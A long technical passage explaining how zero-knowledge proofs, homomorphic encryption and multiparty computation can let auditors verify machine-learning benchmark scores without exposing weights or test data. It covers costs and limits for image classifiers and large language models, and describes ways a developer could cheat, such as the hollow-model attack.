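At 88.3 seconds per image, 1,000 images would take about 25 hours. X-rays would take much longer, because the VGG16 with 15 million weights reads images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a classifier that reads images of 224 × 224 pixels handles 49 times as many pixels. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the whole X-ray test would take about 50 days on one machine, or a day on 50 machines. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has since reduced the time for VGG16 to 12.6 seconds. That is 6.7 times as fast as earlier work and only about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor.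 A similar speed-up would cut the 50 days to about a week.

The developer could reduce the work further by combining proofs with spot checks. It would commit to all 1,000 outputs, use a public random number to pick 100 of them, and prove only those. The auditor would not need the weights, which an ordinary spot check requires, but would lose the near-certainty of a full proof.

### Cheaper checks of the commitment

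Most early work gave little attention to the computation needed to check the commitment. Hashing a weight inside a circuit can take far more constraints than using it in the network. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found that these checks took more than 90% of the proving time for some models with existing methods.

Their system, Artemis, replaces the hash with a commitment to a polynomial. The weights 3 and −2 become the polynomial *w*(*X*) = 3 − 2*X*. After the developer commits to it, a random challenge picks a point, say *X* = 10. The circuit computes *w*(10) = −17 from the weights it uses in the network, and the developer proves that the committed polynomial has the same value there. If the developer used 3 and −1 in the network instead, the circuit would compute −7, which does not match. The real protocol must also hide *w*(10), because it would reveal something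 about the weights.

Evaluating the polynomial takes little more than one multiplication and one addition per weight. For a VGG network, Artemis reduced the overhead of the commitment checks from 11.5 times to 1.1 times. The published speeds of proof systems are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether they include these checks, since a proving time that leaves them out may be less than a tenth of the full time.

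*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. One of its definitions of soundness covers a provider that answers with a different model from the one it committed to, and allows a stated probability of error. That would cover the swap that worries the hospital most, but a developer could also invent outputs without running any model.

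### South and colleagues' evaluation attestations

zkDT and zkCNN each suit one kind of model. South and colleagues built a general system that accepts any model in ONNX, a standard file format. EZKL converts the file into a circuit and produces two keys: a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way, then makes a separate proof for each output. Every proof contains the hash of the weights, so a verifier can see that the same model produced all the outputs. South and colleagues call the complete package a *verifiable evaluation attestation*.

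They measured the proving time per output without GPUs, on hardware comparable to a 10-core Intel machine with a terabyte of memory. The last column multiplies these times by 1,000.

| Model | Weights | Prove one output | Verify it | Proving key | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB | 5 minutes |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB | 52 minutes |
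| LSTM (for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB | 10 hours |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB | 39 hours |
| nanoGPT (small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB | 32 days |

Proving one output of nanoGPT, a single token, takes 20 times as long as proving one from the image generator, although nanoGPT has a quarter as many weights. Proving time depends on the number of operations, but this explains only part of the difference, since nanoGPT's circuit has only 4.7 times as many constraints. The system also rounds the size of each circuit up to the next power of two, which makes nanoGPT's eight times as large. South and colleagues say that proving time grows roughly linearly, but these two models suggest that it can grow faster than that. According to South and colleagues, the main limit on model size is the memory needed for the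 proving key.

Generality also makes proving slower. zkCNN proved an output of a network with 15 million weights in 88 seconds, while this more general system needed 3 seconds for one with about 20,000. The machines differed, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap in time per weight.

South and colleagues offer three ways to package the proofs. The simplest is to publish all of them. For 1,000 outputs of the small image network, the bundle would take up about 15 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in half a minute. Readers can then compute any metric, or compare accuracy between groups of patients. But the proofs reveal every output, and a rival could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The second option is to combine the proofs into one that still lists the outputs, which mainly makes sense on a blockchain, where storage is expensive. The third is to add a circuit that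 checks all the proofs and reveals only a summary, such as the accuracy or the confusion matrix. The hospital would learn more from the confusion matrix than from the accuracy alone. This option takes more computation to prove, and someone has to audit the scoring circuit.

A verifier can still infer the model's general architecture from this system, such as whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, hide the architecture as well and report only a minor overhead. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, also aim to hide it, but without conventional circuits, which take too much memory for networks with large matrices.

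Lycklama and colleagues point out a subtler leak. EZKL's commitment leaves out the random values that would make it fully hiding. As a result, the commitment adds almost no overhead, but anyone who guesses the weights could confirm the guess. Nobody will guess millions of private weights, but a rival could test whether the developer is selling an unchanged copy of a public model.

South and colleagues' proofs also depend on a *trusted setup*, a one-time procedure that creates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge a proof of a false score. EZKL's parameters come from a public ceremony with many contributors and are safe as long as at least one contributor destroyed their part of the secret. Artemis can work without a trusted setup.

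Later systems handle larger models. zkLLM and zkGPT prove that a language model produced a given output, and zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, proves a claimed measurement for committed weights on public evaluation texts. Other tools cover only the scoring. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes zk-nlp-scoring, which proves that a metric such as F1 was computed correctly without revealing the outputs being scored. This doesn't show that a model produced those outputs, so a complete test also needs proofs of the model's run.

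### The proof covers a rounded copy

The tiny classifier's developer trained weights of 0.74 and −0.52, but the proof covers a copy with weights of 3 and −2, which correspond to 0.75 and −0.50. The original and the copy give the same outputs on all four test items. On a new item with the inputs 7 and 10, the original computes 5.18 − 5.20 = −0.02 and outputs "negative", while the copy computes 21 − 20 = 1 and outputs "positive".

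The same happens in real networks. South and colleagues write that the rounded values can differ from the originals by a few percent if the developer accepts lower accuracy to save resources. Some methods go further and alter the model so that proofs need fewer resources. *TeleSparse* (2025) removes some of a network's weights and narrows the range of its internal values so that the lookup tables can be smaller. These changes cut proving time by 46% and memory by 67%, and lower accuracy by about 1%.

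The cleanest solution is to give the hospital outputs from the copy used in the proof. If the developer serves the original instead, the proven score belongs to a different model. The developer can count how often the two disagree. Suppose the copy gets 940 images right and the original gives a different output for 20 images. With only two possible outputs, exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so the original gets between 920 and 960 right. But the hospital must trust the developer's count of 20, because the proof doesn't cover the original. A larger scale reduces the disagreement, but the proof then needs more computing resources. For example, a lookup table with a row for every possible input doubles in size with each extra binary digit.

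South and colleagues recommend repeatedly adjusting the rounding on the benchmark's test set to make sure the copy performs well before starting the computationally intensive proofs. This saves computing time, but it also tunes the copy to the test set. Adjusting the rounding on separate images would avoid this.

A circuit can prove any metric at any threshold, so the hospital still needs a specification written before the test and has to check that the circuit follows it.

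A proof also doesn't show that the developer didn't train on the public test set. The developer would rule this out by committing to the rounded weights before the tester reveals the images, but each set of images could then be used only once. To reuse expensive X-rays, a tester has to keep them secret even while the developer's model classifies them. Weng and colleagues designed pvCNN to make this possible.

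## Proving a score when the test data must also stay secret

A developer who sees the test images can fit a model to them, and a tester who receives the model's weights can copy them. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, note that a buyer who sees the model could also design a test that it fails and then bargain down the price. A hospital that later wants proof of the score sees neither the images nor the weights.

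A test can fail badly if the developer knows its items. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, for any finite test there is a model that answers every test item correctly from stored answers and gets every other input wrong. Luck and colleagues found that their attack can work even when the developer knows only a small fraction of the test items.

pvCNN, the system by Weng and colleagues, is meant to keep the images secret even during the test. It combines zero-knowledge proofs with encryption that allows calculation.

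### Calculating with encrypted numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party calculate with numbers that another party has encrypted. In a toy version, the tester chooses a secret key, here 10,007. To encrypt a number *m* from 0 to 99, the tester picks random whole numbers *e* and *q* and computes

*c* = *m* + 100*e* + 10,007*q*

To decrypt, the tester divides by 10,007, takes the remainder and keeps its last two digits.

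The tiny classifier from the previous section computes the score 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂. Suppose an item has the inputs 4 and 1. With *e* = 3 and *q* = 5, the 4 becomes 50,339. With *e* = 2 and *q* = 8, the 1 becomes 80,257. The developer, who has the weights but not the key, computes 3 × 50,339 − 2 × 80,257 = −9,497 and returns it. The tester adds 10,007 to get the remainder, 510, and keeps the last two digits, 10, which is the correct score.

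The 500 left over in the remainder is *noise*, which comes from the random *e* and helps to hide the number. Noise grows with each operation, and fastest when the developer multiplies two encrypted numbers. For example, the product of 50,339 and 80,257 should decrypt to 4 × 1 = 4. With their noise, the two numbers are 304 and 201, and their product, 61,104, is larger than the key. Dividing by the key therefore leaves a remainder of 1,062, and the tester reads 62 instead of 4. A key above 61,104 would have given the right answer, so longer calculations need larger numbers.

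This toy scheme is easy to break. pvCNN uses a much stronger one, in which encrypted data consist of polynomials with 4,096 coefficients of up to 109 bits each. pvCNN's scheme is *leveled*, meaning its settings allow only a limited number of successive multiplications.

Weng and colleagues estimate that running a whole network this way is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than running it on unencrypted data. The computer has to process thousands of large coefficients instead of multiplying two small numbers, and deeper networks need larger coefficients to leave room for the noise. At that rate, a classifier that normally takes 0.3 seconds per X-ray would take 50 minutes to eight hours. A proof would also have to cover all the extra arithmetic.

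Homomorphic encryption handles additions and multiplications well, but not ReLU. In the encrypted part of the network, pvCNN uses *y*² + *y* instead. This function turns both −3 and 2 into 6, whereas ReLU turns them into 0 and 2. A developer therefore has to train a network with this function and sell that version, or the score will be for a different model from the one sold.

### How pvCNN divides the work

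pvCNN has three requirements. Anyone must be able to check the proof without contacting the developer, because future buyers are unknown at the time of the test and the parties aren't all online together. The weights must stay hidden from users and the images from the developer. Finally, the system must handle images in batches and let a user check the results from several testers at once.

To limit the encrypted work, the developer cuts the network in two. Weng and colleagues call the parts PriorNet and LaterNet:

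1. Each tester publishes a commitment to its images and uploads them in encrypted form. The labels stay unencrypted.
2. The developer publishes commitments to both parts of the network, keeps the first part and sends the second to a server.
3. The developer downloads the encrypted images, runs the first part on them and proves that it did so correctly.
4. A technique called *re-encryption* converts the output from the tester's key to the server's key, so that the server can decrypt it.
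5. The server runs the second part in the clear, compares the predictions with the labels, and publishes the accuracy with a proof.
6. A group of computers combines the proofs from different testers, checks the result and records the verdict on a public platform.

The proofs cover the network layer by layer. A linking proof shows that the commitments to one layer's output and the next layer's input contain the same values, which stops anyone from swapping data between layers.

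### Turning many convolutions into one matrix product

Proving the convolutions takes the most work. Suppose a filter with the weights (2, −1) slides across a one-dimensional image with the pixels (3, 4, 5). It gives 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. The same calculation is a matrix product if the filter appears once for each position, with zeros elsewhere. A second image, (2, 0, 1), becomes a second column:

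| Filter matrix | Image matrix | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |
| 0, 2, −1 | 4, 0 | 3, −1 |
| | 5, 1 | |

More filters add rows and more images add columns. pvCNN pads both matrices with zeros until they are square. For *M* filters and *Mn*² images of *n* × *n* pixels, each matrix has *Mn*² rows and columns.

In an ordinary arithmetic circuit, each connection carries one number and each multiplication needs its own gate. Weng and colleagues let a connection carry a whole matrix, so multiplying two matrices takes only one gate. The proof compares the two sides of the equation using random multipliers. With the multipliers 7, 2, 9 and 4, the four outputs above give 7 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 9 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 45. If the developer changed the 3 to a 5, the total would be 63. When the multipliers are random and very large, a false output matrix has almost no chance of giving the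 right total.

For products of 200 × 200 matrices of random whole numbers, Weng and colleagues' method was 13.9 times faster at proving and 17.6 times faster at set-up than Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK, applied to an ordinary circuit. It also cut the public parameters from 769 to 3.7 megabytes. A matrix product of this size takes 8 million multiplications, close to the 10 million that Weng and colleagues give as Groth16's maximum. Their method handled matrices of 3,360 × 3,360.

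These figures don't show that pvCNN tests a whole network 13.9 times faster, or that it is faster than other systems designed for convolutions. In the paper's growth formulas, proving time is proportional to *M*²*n*⁴ for pvCNN and to *M*²*n*²(*n*² + *m*²) for vCNN and zkCNN, where *m* is the width of a filter. For 28 × 28 pixel images and 5 × 5 filters, the second formula gives a value only 3% larger. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only a direct comparison could show which system is faster, and the experiments don't include one.

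### Combining proofs from several testers

If five testers each supply images, a buyer would have five sets of proofs to check. pvCNN adapts SnarkPack, a method for merging proofs. Suppose one proof requires *a*₁ = *b*₁ and another requires *a*₂ = *b*₂. A verifier can pick a random number *r* and check just one equation:

*a*₁ + *r* · *a*₂ = *b*₁ + *r* · *b*₂

If either original equation is false, at most one value of *r* can make the combined equation true. With more testers, the later terms use *r*², *r*³ and so on. The value of *r* comes from a hash, as in other single-message proofs.

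The buyer is then meant to read the group's verdict on the platform, which means trusting a majority of the group. Checking the proofs personally could be very slow. For one convolution layer and 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the paper reports a 351-megabyte proof that took about 15 hours to verify. For small colour photographs, verification took more than four days. The proofs by South and colleagues for 1,000 outputs of a small image network take half a minute to verify, but they require the images to be public. The pvCNN experiments don't include a verification time for the merged proof, which might be quicker to check.

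### What the server learns

The server receives the output of the first part unencrypted. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the image from it. To prevent this, they rely on choosing the split well or training the network to make reconstruction harder. Their privacy theorem assumes that this protection works. A later split should leak less, but it takes more resources. The table shows this for LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits.

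| Last layer on encrypted data | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 13 s | 5 MB |
| Second convolution | 46 s | 84 MB |
| First fully connected layer | 54 s | 1.7 GB |
| Last fully connected layer | 56 s | 2.1 GB |

The paper's main example splits the network after the first pooling layer, which averages each block of 2 × 2 values. In LeNet-5, this layer turns a 1,024-pixel image into 1,176 numbers, which the server receives. Since there are more numbers than pixels, the image's privacy depends entirely on how hard it is to reconstruct the image from them.

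That becomes much easier if the developer and the server collude. The proofs should still prevent them from faking a score, but the privacy theorem covers only attackers who don't know the weights of the first part. The developer knows these weights and can choose them for the attack. For example, a filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere copies the image. After *y*² + *y* and the averaging, the server would hold an X-ray at half its original resolution, with distorted brightness. Nobody else would notice, because the commitment hides the filter.

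The developer's weights are also at risk. A tester who colludes with the server could submit artificial images, such as a single bright pixel on a black background, and infer the filters from the outputs. The server also receives the second part of the network, which contains nearly all the weights if the split comes after the first pooling layer. The standard LeNet-5 has about 61,000 weights, of which only 150 are in the first convolution. A later split protects both the images and the weights better, but loses most of the savings that splitting the network was meant to provide.

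LeNet-5 was the largest network in the experiments. When it was split after the first fully connected layer and its activation function, 100 encrypted images took 12,687 seconds, or about two minutes each, without any proofs. The paper times the parts separately and gives no total for a complete test with encryption and proofs. X-ray classifiers are typically more than a hundred times larger than LeNet-5, so pvCNN demonstrates the idea but isn't yet a service the hospital's supplier could use.

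### Calculating the score jointly

*Secure multiparty computation* lets the developer and the tester calculate the score together without showing each other their data. It needs no server that sees intermediate results. In one common method, the tester splits a pixel value of 7 into two random-looking shares, say 58 and 49, and sends one to the developer. The shares add up to 107, which is 7 if the numbers wrap round at 100. The developer splits each weight in the same way. Each side can add shares by itself, but to multiply them, the two sides must exchange more random-looking messages.

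Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tested almost exactly the case in the running example. They ran a chest X-ray classifier with 7 million weights on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. The joint calculation didn't noticeably change the results, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 either way. But each image took 15 minutes instead of 0.3 seconds and required the two machines to exchange 60 gigabytes. At that rate, 1,000 X-rays would take one pair of machines ten days and generate 60 terabytes of traffic. Soin and colleagues argue that this may still be quicker than negotiating legal agreements to share data, which can take weeks or months.

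Later systems are much faster. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for private benchmarking that includes EzPC, a system for two-party computation. On machines with H100 GPUs, the image network VGG16 needed 0.33 seconds and 0.32 gigabytes of traffic per image, so 1,000 images would take under six minutes. The 7-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 2 took 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05, with about 39 gigabytes of traffic. Protected hardware added only about 1% to the model's running time.

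Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle for an image classifier. A bigger problem is that EzPC assumes *semi-honest* parties, who may try to learn each other's secrets but follow the protocol. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), which presents software for private evaluation, makes the same assumption. This assumption is odd for a test meant to catch a dishonest developer. Buchsbaum and colleagues recommend protocols that also withstand cheating, and tried one that uses three servers and stays secure if at most one is corrupt. With this protocol, running 32 small decision trees on a loan applicant's data took 15.4 seconds. Even such a protocol accepts whatever model the developer enters, unless it also checks the weights against a published commitment.

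A joint calculation gives outsiders little assurance that a score is correct, because a developer and a tester who collude can skip it and publish any score they like. Peng and colleagues rate the ability to verify results as "limited" for multiparty computation, "none" for homomorphic encryption alone and "strong" for zero-knowledge proofs.

| Method | Who must be online | Who can check the score later |
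|---|---|---|
| pvCNN | Developer and server, at different times | Anyone, in principle |
| Two-party computation | Developer and tester together, for the whole test | Only those two |
| Three-server computation | All three servers together | Only the participants, if at most one server is corrupt |
| Protected hardware | The machine, once both sides have uploaded their files | Anyone who trusts the chip maker and has the signed record |

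A tester could also show an auditor good items and then use poor ones in the secret test. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose that the tester prove, during the test, that the items in use match the commitment the auditor checked.

Buchsbaum and colleagues propose limiting what repeated scores reveal about secret images by adding random noise to each score, comparing the result with the pass mark, and announcing only "pass" or "fail". In theory, the number of models that *n* test items can serve then grows almost as fast as *n*². But the constants in their theorem are so large that it requires about six million items to distinguish models ten points above the pass mark from models ten points below it with a 10% chance of any error. A tester with 1,000 X-rays gets no useful guarantee from the theorem and should still retire the images after a few tests.

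If the hospital owns labelled X-rays, it could more simply act as the tester itself. It would take part in the joint calculation, so it wouldn't need a proof that convinces outsiders. The score would also measure how well the model performs on the hospital's own patients. The hospital would still need a protocol that withstands a cheating developer, and a commitment that ties the tested weights to the model it buys.

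## Proofs for large language models: cost and limits

The evaluation system by South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 weights. Commercial language models have billions of weights, and a single answer can be thousands of tokens long. Newer systems are fast enough to prove such answers, but they don't all prove the same thing.

Nearly all of these models are *transformers*, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* compares every token with the earlier ones, and a *feed-forward* part then processes each token separately. The model writes its answer one token at a time, but once the answer exists, a proof can use a single pass over the question and answer together, which gives the model's prediction at every position. The circuit can then check each answer token against the prediction for its position.

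### What 1,000 answers would cost

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves outputs of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion public weights, on one GPU. A question and answer with a combined 4,096 tokens take 92.5 seconds to prove, at a rental cost of 6.4 cents. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that comes to

1,000 × 92.5 s = 92,500 s, or about 26 hours and $64.

Reasoning models write much longer answers. At 16,384 tokens, one proof takes 397.5 seconds, so the benchmark takes 4.6 days and costs about $280. Proving time grows slightly faster than answer length because the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the length. The five runs in the sample specification for ChestReader would take 23 days and cost $1,400. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. A proof for 32,000 tokens didn't fit in the GPU's memory.

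Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but this ratio is too high for reasoning models, which write long answers. The timed sequences contained only 16 generated tokens, and a model reads a question much faster than it writes an answer. Solberg's software generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, so an answer of 15,000 tokens takes nine minutes, which is longer than its proof takes. If the GPU works on 32 answers at once, each answer takes about 35 seconds of GPU time, and its proof takes roughly 11 times as long.

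Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, which is a larger problem for a closed model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal the weights. A test with 1,000 questions and five runs per question would take 5,000 proofs, so a developer would pass that number during the fourth test.

If the weights are public, anyone with a suitable GPU can check a stored answer of this length by running the model over it once, which takes about 1.3 seconds. Checking all 1,000 answers this way would cost less than a dollar. The proofs cost $64 to make, take up about 141 gigabytes and take five hours to check on one processor core. In this case, they are useful mainly to verifiers who have no such GPU.

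### What the published proving times cover

Other systems hide the weights. The table gives their headline times, with Sable for comparison.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million weights | One run of the model | 3,652 s, 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s, A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | One run, length not stated | 21.8 s, 16-core processor |
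| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, with one output token checked for each | 223 s, H100 GPU |
| Sable (weights not hidden) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens, with every token of the answer checked | 92.5 s, RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | A random sample of the computation behind one reply | 450 s, RTX 6000D GPU |

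ZKML (2024) is a compiler that turns many kinds of model into circuits. zkLLM uses special methods for attention and lookup tables, and proved a run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving runs on 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens would take nine days on one GPU.

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports a proving time of less than 25 seconds, but for a model about a hundred times smaller than zkLLM's. The paper's own comparison puts zkLLM at 15.8 seconds on GPT-2, so the drop from zkLLM's 803 seconds to zkGPT's 22 comes from the smaller model, not a better method. The missing text length matters too. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads, and going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied proving times by about 1.8. Without the number of tokens, a reader can't use a proving time to estimate how long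 a whole benchmark would take to prove.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That is too little for a written report but enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. In a sample of 2,000 MMLU questions, each preceded by five worked examples, Solberg counted about 700 tokens per question, so most should fit within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. At 24 questions per batch, 1,000 questions would take 42 batches, or 2.6 hours on one GPU, which is already practical for a closed model with a multiple-choice test.

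In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, set out to prove that replies were computed correctly by a model exactly as its provider runs it, without first converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. The provider's software records intermediate values during the run. Afterwards, a random draw selects pieces of the computation, and the proof shows that each selected piece is correct within rounding error.

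By default, FlashProve-Next is designed to catch a provider when at least half of the computation, or at least half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. That is reasonable for detecting a cheaper substitute model, because nearly all of its computation and tokens would break them. But someone forging a test score could run the real model honestly and then change only the letter that gives the answer. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow one changed token in any reply longer than ten tokens. The system is therefore better suited to checking which model a customer receives than to proving a benchmark score.

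### zkLLMPoT, a proof of loss on the auditor's texts

zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, avoids generated answers altogether. It measures *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30, or 0.77 per token. The protocol calls the developer the trainer and works as follows:

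1. The auditor fixes the objective, such as the loss on medical text, and the range of values that will pass. The trainer turns the model's architecture and this objective into a circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only now does the auditor choose the texts and send them.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, computes the value *v*, and commits to *v* and to the intermediate results of every layer.
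5. Starting from the last layer, the trainer uses the sumcheck protocol to reduce a claim about the layer's output to a claim about its input and another about its weights. The claim about the input becomes the output claim for the layer below.
6. The auditor checks that these claims form an unbroken chain down to the texts, and that the claims about weights match the commitment. If *v* is also in the agreed range, the model passes.

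The auditor also rebuilds every lookup table, because a trainer who supplied the tables could change the functions that the network applies.

*Softmax*, the step in attention that turns comparison scores into weights adding up to 1, takes most of the proving time (56% to 64% in the smaller models). It needs exponentials, and a single lookup table covering every possible input would be huge, so zkLLMPoT splits each input into digits and looks up each digit in its own table. For example, e^(−345) equals e^(−300) × e^(−40) × e^(−5), so three tables with ten entries each can replace one with a thousand.

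The auditor can choose other objectives, such as the difference in loss between two groups of patients or the probability given to the correct answers on a labelled test, but none of these measures accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it picks the most probable option, it is right when the other three have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6, but the loss is the same in both cases. Proving accuracy would need an additional circuit that finds the most probable option.

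Liang and colleagues report that zkLLMPoT, run on an A100 GPU with 512 tokens, takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Producing proofs for 1,000 texts with the 13-billion-weight model would take about 36 hours. zkLLM took 803 seconds on the same type of GPU, but for four times as many tokens, so zkLLMPoT is only about 1.5 times as fast per token.

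These timings cover only the main operations of a transformer. The researchers timed each operation separately on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, then added up the times based on how often each model uses each operation. For the larger models, they estimated part of the total from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and about half an hour for 13 billion weights. Each audit also needs new commitments to the intermediate results, which the paper doesn't time separately. A complete proof would still have to join all the operations into one chain, hide the intermediate values and run on actual weights and text. Until someone times a complete proof, 131 seconds is better read as a lower estimate.

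### A valid proof from a hollow model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains why a valid proof for a language model's answer doesn't establish that a large model wrote it. Suppose a provider advertises a model with 80 layers, publishes a commitment to its secret weights and supplies valid proofs for its answers. Each proof establishes that the committed weights produce the output under the declared architecture, but not that the provider did as much work as a model of that size normally requires.

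Each layer of a transformer adds its results to its input:

output = input + (result of the layer) × (output weights)

If a layer's output weights are all zero, the layer returns its input unchanged. A provider could place a 40-layer model inside an 80-layer architecture, fill the other 40 layers with such *ghost weights* and skip them when serving customers. A provider can also make a model look wider by repeating its contents. If the small model represents a token by the numbers (2, 6), the widened model uses (2, 6, 2, 6) and contains a second copy of the small model's weights. Repeating the numbers doesn't change their average or spread, so the steps that use these values to rescale the numbers are unaffected. The provider needs to compute only one copy.

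The outputs are identical to the small model's, and nobody can tell a hollow model from a genuine one by comparing proofs. A proof must still cover the full declared architecture, but the provider saves money if it must prove only the few answers an auditor selects. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof systems are sound. The attack also requires secret weights, because anyone could find the zeros or copies in public weights.

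The hollow model's proven test score is still correct. If it gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, its committed weights achieve 94%, and a customer who receives answers from those weights is using the model that was tested. The claim about its size is false, which matters if the price or a regulation depends on the number of weights, or if a buyer expects a larger model to handle cases outside the test better.

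### Rounding, sampling, tools and graders

A classifier's test ends by comparing an output with a label. Tests of language models often involve more steps, some of which are hard to prove.

As with smaller networks, a proof made with Sable covers a rounded copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this copy scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. It chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Rounding can also change how a model writes. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the whole-number version of another model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Its score fell from 93.9% to 92.2%.

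A proof can also cover random choice of words. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, "negative" 0.3 and "unclear" 0.1. A random number between 0 and 1 then selects the answer: "positive" up to 0.6, "negative" from there to 0.9, and "unclear" above that. If the number is 0.72, the circuit checks that the answer is "negative". In Sable, this added almost nothing to the proving time. The random numbers must not come from the developer. Sable derives them from a value that the client supplies, and a benchmark could use a public beacon.

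The proof should also cover where the answer ends. A reasoning model may write "positive", reconsider and conclude "negative". If the correct answer is "positive", a developer could gain a point by cutting the text after the first word. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept the shortened text as a valid reply, while Sable also checks the rule for stopping.

Tool use is harder to prove because the results come from outside the model. A proof can show what the model wrote after receiving a search result, but not that the search engine returned that result. The search engine's operator would have to sign its results. If the tool is a calculator or another program that always gives the same output for the same input, the verifier can rerun it, or the developer can prove that run as well.

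If a second language model grades the answers, its grading must also be checked. When the grader's weights and the answers are public, verifiers can rerun the grader. Otherwise the developer needs a second set of proofs. For a 32-billion-weight grader that reads 4,096 tokens per answer, Sable's figures imply that these proofs would take another 26 hours and $64. They would show that the grader gave the stated marks, even if something in an answer had caused it to give a wrong mark.

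Agents combine all of these problems. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verifying the proof in 0.28 seconds. If an agent takes 20 turns and rereads its growing history each time, proving each turn separately would process about ten times as many tokens as proving the final transcript in a single pass. The single pass works only if the history stays intact. Some test software deletes or summarises old messages, as in ARC-AGI-3, and the proof then has to reproduce what the model saw at each step.

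A proof that covers only the model's computation also leaves out the environment the agent acts in. In a puzzle game with fixed rules, a verifier can replay the agent's moves and check whether it completed the level. Nobody can recreate the page an agent saw on a live website, so the tester would have to run a fixed copy of the site or sign a record of each response from it.

### Proving part of the test

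Proving only a random sample of the committed answers saves far more with a large language model than with a small classifier. For answers of 16,384 tokens, Sable could produce 60 proofs in under seven hours for about $17, instead of taking 4.6 days and $280 to prove them all. But even if all 60 proofs are valid, a reported score of 94% supports a true score of only about 89%. With 300 proofs, which would cost about $83, the margin shrinks from about five points to one. If the developer fails to supply a selected proof, the tester should treat that answer as false. Otherwise, the developer could claim a technical problem whenever a forged answer is selected.

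Another approach proves a random part of every answer. Song describes a system by Lim and Yong that divides one run of the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 model into 163 blocks and proves five, three of them chosen at random. This takes 1,259 seconds. A dishonest developer needs only one false block to change an answer, and three random picks have about a 2% chance of finding it. If 30 of 1,000 answers were changed, proving part of every answer would take over two weeks and have about a 43% chance of catching at least one change. For checking a test score, proving some answers completely is better than proving a small part of each.

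Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can cover parts of a test that proofs can't. A tester could run the whole test in a TEE, including the tools and the grader, and ask the developer to prove a random sample of the model's answers. To forge many answers, the developer would then have to break the TEE and also happen to have no forged answer selected for proof. However, the weights would have to enter the TEE, so the developer would lose the main advantage of a zero-knowledge proof.

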